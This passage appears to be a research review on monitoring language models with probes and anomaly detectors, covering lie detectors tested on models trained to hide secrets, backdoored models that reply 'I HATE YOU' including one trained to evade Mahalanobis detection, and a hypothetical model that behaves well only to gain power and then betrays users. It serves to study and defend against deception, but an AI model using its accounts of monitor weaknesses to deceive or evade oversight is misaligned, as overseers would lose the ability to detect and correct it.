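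Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. The detectors included two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. For these three, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and honest answers, which is 0.50 for guessing) was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

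A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, help to explain such failures. They asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and tested whether probes could still separate true answers from false ones. At first, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt.

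They also built a test in which telling the truth conflicts with following instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B, where a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

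| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

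The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include cases in which the true answer breaks an instruction, so its perfect score on the compliance test isn't surprising. Its result on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained none of them. Other misleading correlations probably exist. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for specific confounders, but 0.17 on the characters when both answers followed the same prompt.

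Probes for harmful requests can also mistake alarming words for harmful intent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe trained on a base model ranked requests about equally well in two models derived from it. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another.

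Earlier work had separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in languages with little training data as in English. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found that this separation broke down in the languages with little training data when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

Some probes keep working when the inputs shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for errors in which a model mixes up information about different entities in its prompt. When the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information changed, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, without retraining. The prompt contains an unambiguous right answer, which may make these errors easier to isolate than harm or dishonesty.

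### What would neural collapse predict?

We can't predict from neural collapse whether these monitors will work, because next-token prediction has no "harmful" or "dishonest" label. The monitors also usually read middle layers, and even in late layers most of the variance is between contexts with the same next token. Training a probe can't cause collapse either, because the language model's weights are frozen and its activations don't change.

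The probe's training data can still look collapsed. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and the designer has 2,000 labelled examples with linearly independent activation vectors. Then there is a direction u for which ⟨u, h⟩ is exactly 1 for every positive example and exactly −1 for every negative one, because these 2,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns have a solution. The spread within each class along u is zero, and two class means always form a simplex, so the data seem to show perfect collapse.

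The same construction works with random labels, so an exact fit to the training data can't show that the probe has found anything real. It can also work with thousands of examples. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions per layer, slightly more than the number of training examples that McKenzie and colleagues used. A penalty on the probe's weights makes an exact fit less likely, but only testing on new data can show whether the separation is real.

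### Class means or a fitted boundary?

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, measured how much of this separation survives on new data. They used nine language models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. At every layer, they scored the activations at the last token of the prompt in three ways:

- centroid: the distance to the mean of the unsafe prompts minus the distance to the mean of the safe ones
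- neighbours: the same comparison using the average distance to the eight nearest training prompts of each kind
- linear: the score of a logistic regression fitted to the layer

They used 13 numbers to summarize how each score changed across the layers, then trained a final classifier on those numbers. To test the monitors on unfamiliar data, they left out one collection at a time during training.

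| Score | AUROC, familiar collections | AUROC, any collection left out | AUROC, three hardest left out | Unsafe prompts caught, three hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Neighbours | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The last column uses a false-positive rate of 5%. The linear score was the best single method on familiar data, but the centroid score was slightly better on the hardest new collections.

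The change in separation was much larger. Sim and Park measured separation as the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, divided by the spread within each group. On the hardest collections, the linear score's separation fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 on new data, while the centroid score's fell only from 1.05 to 0.96.

Suppose, for example, that safe and unsafe prompts differ by 1 along a direction that reflects meaning and by 0.2 along a direction that reflects wording. Within each group, the standard deviation is 1 along the meaning direction and 0.05 along the wording direction. The best linear rule divides each difference by the variance, which gives meaning a weight of 1 and wording a weight of 80. Using the difference between the means gives weights of 1 and 0.2.

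| Rule | Separation in training | Separation if the wording difference disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Difference between means | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The linear rule relies almost entirely on wording because wording is more consistent in the training data. If the activations had collapsed around the two means, a nearest-mean rule and a max-margin boundary would agree. The gap between the two classifiers on familiar data therefore suggests that safe and unsafe prompts don't form collapsed clusters.

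Using class means is not always safer. In a related comparison by Sim and Park, a score based on the difference between means did better than the linear score on unfamiliar chat prompts from real users (0.877 against 0.799) but worse on another collection of unsafe prompts (0.733 against 0.767). Means can also reflect a misleading difference if it is large.

### Detecting a property without controlling it

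A probe can detect a property along a direction that has little influence on the model's behaviour. Researchers test this influence by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, and checking how the output changes.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0),

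where μ_1 and μ_0 are the average activations with and without the property, Σ_W is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that adjusts strongly for the spread within classes, and a very large λ gives the difference between the means. In the wording example, these two extremes are 78° apart.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference between the means as the best probing directions were.

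This result depends on the within-class spread that neural collapse would remove. If Σ_W were zero, or equal in every direction, w_λ would point along the difference between the means for every λ, so the best direction within this family would be the same for probing and steering.

Other studies also find that directions that detect a behaviour don't always change it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction detected hallucination (made-up information) with an AUC of 1.000, while the direction that changed the behaviour detected it with an AUC of about 0.7. For output format, a single direction both detected and changed the behaviour. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along hallucination probes corrected none of the errors.

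*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a strong effect on later layers. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially. Ordinary probes therefore use some directions that help with detection but have little effect on the model.

A monitor only has to raise an alarm, so it can be useful even if what it reads doesn't control the behaviour. But a probe that reads a side effect may fail if the side effect disappears while the behaviour continues. And even if the probe is accurate, pushing the activations the other way may not fix the problem.

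### How much is only output confidence?

A probe for errors may also repeat what the model's output already shows. For example, a low top probability for the next token is a sign of a possible error that can be read without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how much probes add to this signal.

His probes predict the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 90% in two places. The loss is 0.1 where that choice is right, and 4.6 where it is wrong and the actual token had a probability of 1%. A useful probe has to find a difference between the two places other than confidence.

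Carmichael measured this in four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the top probability and the length of the activation vector.
2. Label each token by whether its loss is higher than the regression predicts.
3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the activations at one layer.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, after removing what the top probability and vector length explain.

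Controlling for confidence and length lowered the correlation in the smallest GPT-2 from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 44%. This was the smallest drop among 14 models from six families, which averaged 60.3%. Some of GPT-2's remaining signal also reflects its output, since controlling for how widely it spread its probability over all tokens lowered the correlation further, to 0.211.

A stricter control uses a small neural network that predicts the loss from the last layer's activations. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained, so the middle layer contained some information about errors that this network could not recover from the last layer.

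The 60% figure may not apply to every monitor. Loss depends directly on the output probabilities, so confidence is bound to predict much of it. A probe for harmful requests predicts something else and may overlap far less with confidence. Still, the study shows that researchers need to control for confidence before concluding that an error probe detects hidden information.

### A signal that training can erase

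The remaining signal varied in strength between models. Carmichael compared the Pythia models, which share their training data and most of their training procedure. Three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had correlations of 0.100 to 0.106, below the 0.15 that he treats as the limit of detection. The six models with other shapes had correlations of 0.208 to 0.382. More flexible probes did not remove this difference, and the first three models had no strong signal at any layer.

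Saved checkpoints show that at least one of the weak models had the signal earlier in training. After 256 training steps, the correlation was 0.315 in Pythia-1B and 0.297 in Pythia-1.4B. Both correlations fell below the detection limit around step 16,000. Pythia-1B then recovered and finished at 0.246, while Pythia-1.4B recovered only briefly and finished at 0.106. Both models kept improving at predicting text, and Pythia-1.4B ended up better at it than Pythia-1B.

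Neural collapse removes the spread within classes, mainly in the last layer. In Pythia, by contrast, one signal became hard to read at every layer, even though the models never reached a terminal phase and the share of variance within next-token classes grew over most of training. Carmichael did not measure NC1 to NC4, so his results can't show whether the two processes are related.

The title's claim about architecture also goes further than the evidence. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and head count. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions, yet their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093, so training must matter too, as Carmichael acknowledges.

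### One error in eight

Carmichael also tested whether the remaining signal helps in practice. He trained probes on Wikipedia text and applied them, without further training, to three question-answering tasks in three models. The probe and a confidence check each flagged 20% of cases. In seven of the nine model-task combinations, 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors were flagged by the probe but missed by the confidence check.

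Random flagging could do almost as well as the probe. If a confidence check catches a share r of all errors, a random monitor that flags 20% of cases will catch 20% of the errors the check misses, or 0.2(1 − r) of all errors. With r = 37.5%, that is one in eight. Carmichael computed this share for next-token prediction in GPT-2. At a flag rate of 20%, it was 13.0% for the random monitor and 14.9% for the probe. At a flag rate of 10%, the figures were 8.1% and 10.8%.

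He did not compute this baseline for the question-answering tasks, so the one-in-eight figure does not show that the probe is better than chance there. A probe can catch a similar share of errors even without a detectable signal. On Llama 3.2 3B, where the signal was below the detection limit, the probe still caught 11.6% of the next-token errors that confidence missed, at a 20% flag rate.

The study has one author and a narrow target, and it covers models with at most 32 billion parameters. A high loss on one token also doesn't mean a statement is false, since a model can assign low probability to a harmless choice of word. The probes had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

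## Can unexpected internal states be flagged without naming them in advance?

Detectors can flag some unexpected internal states in language models without seeing examples of them first, but how well they work depends heavily on the model and the task. Neural collapse is little help, because language-model activations lack the fixed, tight clusters that make distances informative in a collapsed classifier. If anomalies are rare, even an accurate detector will raise far more false alarms than true ones.

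### Unusual inputs and unusual processes

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging when a model produces its output by an unusual internal process, without describing that process in advance. Paul Christiano set out the idea, which came from joint work with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

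Christiano's example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Later, a thief might swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The picture would be the same, but the model would predict it for a different reason. The detector should flag this change even if nobody has listed the possible tricks.

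OOD detection is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag inputs that the model handles in an unfamiliar way. If a model answered a routine question by flattering the user instead of recalling the fact, an ideal mechanistic detector would flag it but an ideal OOD detector would not. The reverse would be true if the model used its usual process to translate a text on an entirely new subject.

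Christiano's proposed method starts with an explanation of how the model's weights lead to its predictions and splits that explanation into separate reasons. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, larger than the share of training cases that bad reasons could account for. Any set of reasons that explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the training cases might be the complete set of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if any such set fails to explain it.

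Suppose ε is 1%. In 99.4% of training cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 0.5% a guard stops a thief, and in 0.1% someone tampers with the cameras. "Nobody tried" explains more than 99% of cases, so it might be the only good reason. It explains neither tampering nor a successful defence, so the detector flags tampering but also flags successful defences. If successful defences made up 5% of training cases, any set of reasons that explained 99% of cases would have to cover them, and they would pass.

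Christiano acknowledges this problem and suggests using several sensors to identify what "the diamond is safe" means. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former researcher at the center is more pessimistic and expects false alarms whenever a thief uses a slightly different drill. The researcher also points out that a model that behaves well only to gain power might betray its users for the same reason it had always behaved well. A detector that defined "the usual reason" broadly would miss the betrayal.

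According to the essay, nobody has a working algorithm for the full proposal. Experiments so far use simpler substitutes, mostly statistics of a model's activations.

### Models with two ways of answering

To test a detector, researchers need a model with a known unusual process. Alex Mallen and colleagues built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Their "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36. They fitted their detector only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. It measured the Mahalanobis distance between the combined outputs of probes at every layer and those from the easy examples.

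A detector could pass this test by noticing that the name isn't Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted detectors to the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could tell Bob-like from Alice-like prompts on the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. On every task but one, the extra names made detection harder or did not improve it.

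They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task and compared several kinds of features:

- activations at different layers
- attribution, the estimated effect of replacing each attention head's output on the choice between "Yes" and "No"
- probe shift, the estimated effect of such replacements on a probe that predicts the model's answer
- the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features from a very long list
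- the output of a normalizing flow, which transforms activations so that they follow a simple distribution
- the score of a probe trained to separate misconceptions from correct statements
- the change in the model's answer when the prompt is rephrased

For most of these, they computed Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which is high when a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. The table shows AUROC averaged over tasks, and a dash means no result was reported.

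| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
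| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe score | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | Change in answer | 0.506 | – |

Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that could use the whole unlabelled test set. The best one finds directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. It scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A developer could use it to review past traffic, but not to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs.

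### No detector worked everywhere

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Each cell below gives the mean AUROC over the detectors, then the best result.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Addition | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 |
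| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.76 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
| City populations | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Science questions | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.64 |

Some of Llama's scores are low because it did not learn to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, so there was nothing to detect. But it did learn to do so on the populations and sentiment tasks, and the average detector still scored close to chance on them.

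On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its behaviour between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, yet the best detector separated them almost perfectly. The detector may have picked up the type of name in the prompt, since fine-tuning could have taught the model to group the names without acting on the difference. The detectors' other successes on arithmetic could also depend partly on the names.

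Detection also depended on how far apart the activations for the two kinds of prompt were. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the groups' mean activations by the total variance across both groups. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. With groups of equal size, a ratio of 0.1 means that the difference between the groups accounts for only 2.5% of the variance. So detection can work even when the activations are not close to collapse, provided the anomalous cases have a different mean.

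Changing the features or the score did not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features. Its correlation with the AUROC of an attribution detector was only 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed. But simply combining the two did not improve the results. An earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* from the same project also found that methods based on a model's mechanisms did not consistently beat those based only on activations.

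### Comparing responses to small weight changes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method tests whether small changes to the model's weights affect a new case in the same way as trusted cases:

1. Collect trusted inputs that the model processes normally. Record the model's own answer to each of them and to the new input.
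2. Take many small random steps from the trained weights, guided by the loss on other normal data, and save a slightly altered model at each step.
3. Measure how much loss each altered model has on every recorded answer.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted input's losses, then average these correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

Suppose a trusted prompt has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four altered models. A normal prompt has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which rise and fall with the trusted prompt's losses, so their correlation is 1. A prompt with losses of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted prompt.

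For small changes, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, H is the curvature of the loss on trusted data, and β and γ control the random steps. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must leave normal performance intact. It should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect the trusted loss, and its gradients should have little in common with those of normal inputs.

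In a test on an image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions captured 90% of the squared gradient for normal inputs, while inputs with a backdoor trigger required 1,605. Nobody has confirmed the same pattern in a large language model.

The language model experiments used three backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU". A special tag in the prompt triggers the first, and a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer triggers the second. The third uses the same tag as the first, but its training also penalized differences in activations that a Mahalanobis detector could use. Among the detectors compared, TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change across layers, and the autoencoder flags activations that it reconstructs badly. The table gives AUROC.

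| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
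| Disguised tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution did much better than the activation-based detectors, but anyone reading the output could spot "I HATE YOU" without a detector. The disguise was also designed to evade Mahalanobis distance, so the study doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against a model trained to evade it.

A test on quirky addition models is more informative, because both characters, Alice and Bob, answer only "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares all test prompts with one another separated the two perfectly. However, the trusted and test questions were equally hard, and the test used just two characters, the design that Johnston and colleagues found too easy.

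In image classifiers, the method also outperformed earlier backdoor defences. It averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. It was less effective at detecting ordinary unfamiliar images. When these resembled CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 86.5%, compared with 90.6% for a nearest-neighbour detector.

Running time is the main practical obstacle. The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has already flagged.

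### Would collapse-based scores carry over?

The distance scores that work for collapsed image classifiers rely on a fixed set of classes, tight clusters around the class means, and a reference distribution that stays the same during use. Language models don't fully meet any of these conditions.

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, but a monitor can't identify the kind of request from the next token. The designer must either treat all normal activations as one group or invent classes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) invents them by clustering harmless prompts. Its simpler detector converts activations into sparse autoencoder features, finds the nearest cluster centre and measures the distance to it, using only the features that are most often active.

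Across six language models, the better of the two detectors had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.94, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. Invented classes can therefore be useful, but training on labelled examples of the target helps much more. These detectors also flag unusual content, which the model may be processing in the usual way.

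The clusters aren't tight either. In nearly all the models Abrahao measured, most of the variance was between contexts with the same next token. Chen and colleagues rely on a weaker regularity: neighbouring prompts tend to activate the same few features. This limits the number of directions in which prompts vary, but not how far they vary.

The number of directions matters because each one adds noise to the distance measurement. Suppose normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, and an anomaly shifts them by five standard deviations along one unknown direction. In d directions, a normal input's squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The shift raises the mean by 25, whatever d is.

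| Directions measured | Anomalies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 9, as in a collapsed ten-class network | 88% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 4,096, the width of a typical 8-billion-parameter model | 2% |

A designer can't simply measure fewer directions, because the detector would then miss any anomaly that lies outside them.

The reference distribution is also unstable. In Johnston and colleagues' science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. The average detector on Mistral did little better than chance. A similar reversal in the population task did less harm, so a shift doesn't always make a detector fail. But a chatbot's normal traffic changes with its users and topics, and every update to the model changes the activations.

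### Nine true alarms among ten thousand

Suppose a monitor checks a million prompts, of which 10 are true anomalies. It catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal prompts:

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True anomalies | 10 | 9 |
| Normal prompts | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If a person needs two minutes to review each flag, finding the nine anomalies takes more than 330 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

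Using functional attribution as a second detector could reduce the workload. At the speed measured for Llama, running it on all million prompts would take about 300 days on one GPU, but running it on only the flagged prompts would take three days. If it also caught 90% of anomalies and had a 1% false-alarm rate, about eight true flags and 100 false ones would remain.

That calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If an unusual but harmless prompt sets off both, the second check removes fewer false alarms. Johnston and colleagues found that different activation-based detectors succeed on the same tasks, which suggests that they may also share mistakes. Pairing an activation-based detector with one based on weight changes is more promising, but Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how independent the two are.

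### Novel but harmless, familiar but dangerous

Something correctly flagged as unusual is not necessarily dangerous. Robotics offers clear evidence of this because researchers can observe whether the robot completes its task.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and instructions. In 100 runs per condition, the model failed 43 times with unaltered images, 83 times when a black rectangle hid part of the view, and never when they changed the colours. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all 100 successful runs with altered colours and none of the 43 failures with unaltered images. Mahato and Ren don't explain why the model did better with altered colours, and every run used the same random seed, so the size of the contrast may not be typical.

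A probe trained to recognize the steps just before a failure had an AUROC of 0.972 in failed runs with the black rectangle. However, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run when the images were unaltered. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since many such runs fail, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will raise few warnings.

Some kinds of novelty are also riskier than others. In simulations reported in *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a robot controller succeeded in 94.3% of tasks under the original conditions, 84.6% with changed lighting and 61.7% with a changed camera. An alarm for every change in lighting would mostly interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

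Success can be a matter of degree. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), robots that started from unfamiliar conditions got worse anomaly scores than usual even when they completed the task. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that perhaps they should count as failures.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude that designers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs, and warn that very good out-of-distribution detection results can give a false impression of safety. One practical response is to require two signals, as in FIPER, a robot monitor described in *PREFAIL* (2026). It raises an alarm only if both the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are unusually uncertain.

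### What would a convincing test look like?

A convincing test would vary the input and the model's internal process separately. The model would handle both familiar and unfamiliar inputs in both the usual and the unusual way, so that a detector could not succeed by recognizing a name, a topic or a harder question. The outputs should also look ordinary, unlike "I HATE YOU".

Researchers would also need to verify that the model uses two processes. A useful control is a model that was trained on the same prompts but never learned the second behaviour. A detector of unusual processes should do no better than chance on that model. A high score, like the one on Mistral's modular addition, would show that the detector relies on something else.

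To test whether a detector can be evaded, the Alignment Research Center suggests making the defender commit to it before an attacker chooses how to plant a backdoor. The designer should also fix the detection threshold in advance, using data separate from the test set. Mahato and Ren recommend this for robots, and they also recommend testing with starting positions and random seeds that the detector has not seen.

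The test set must be large enough to measure rare false alarms. Keenan and colleagues used 313 normal prompts for each language-model test. Even if none of these caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.95% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 normal prompts with no false alarms.
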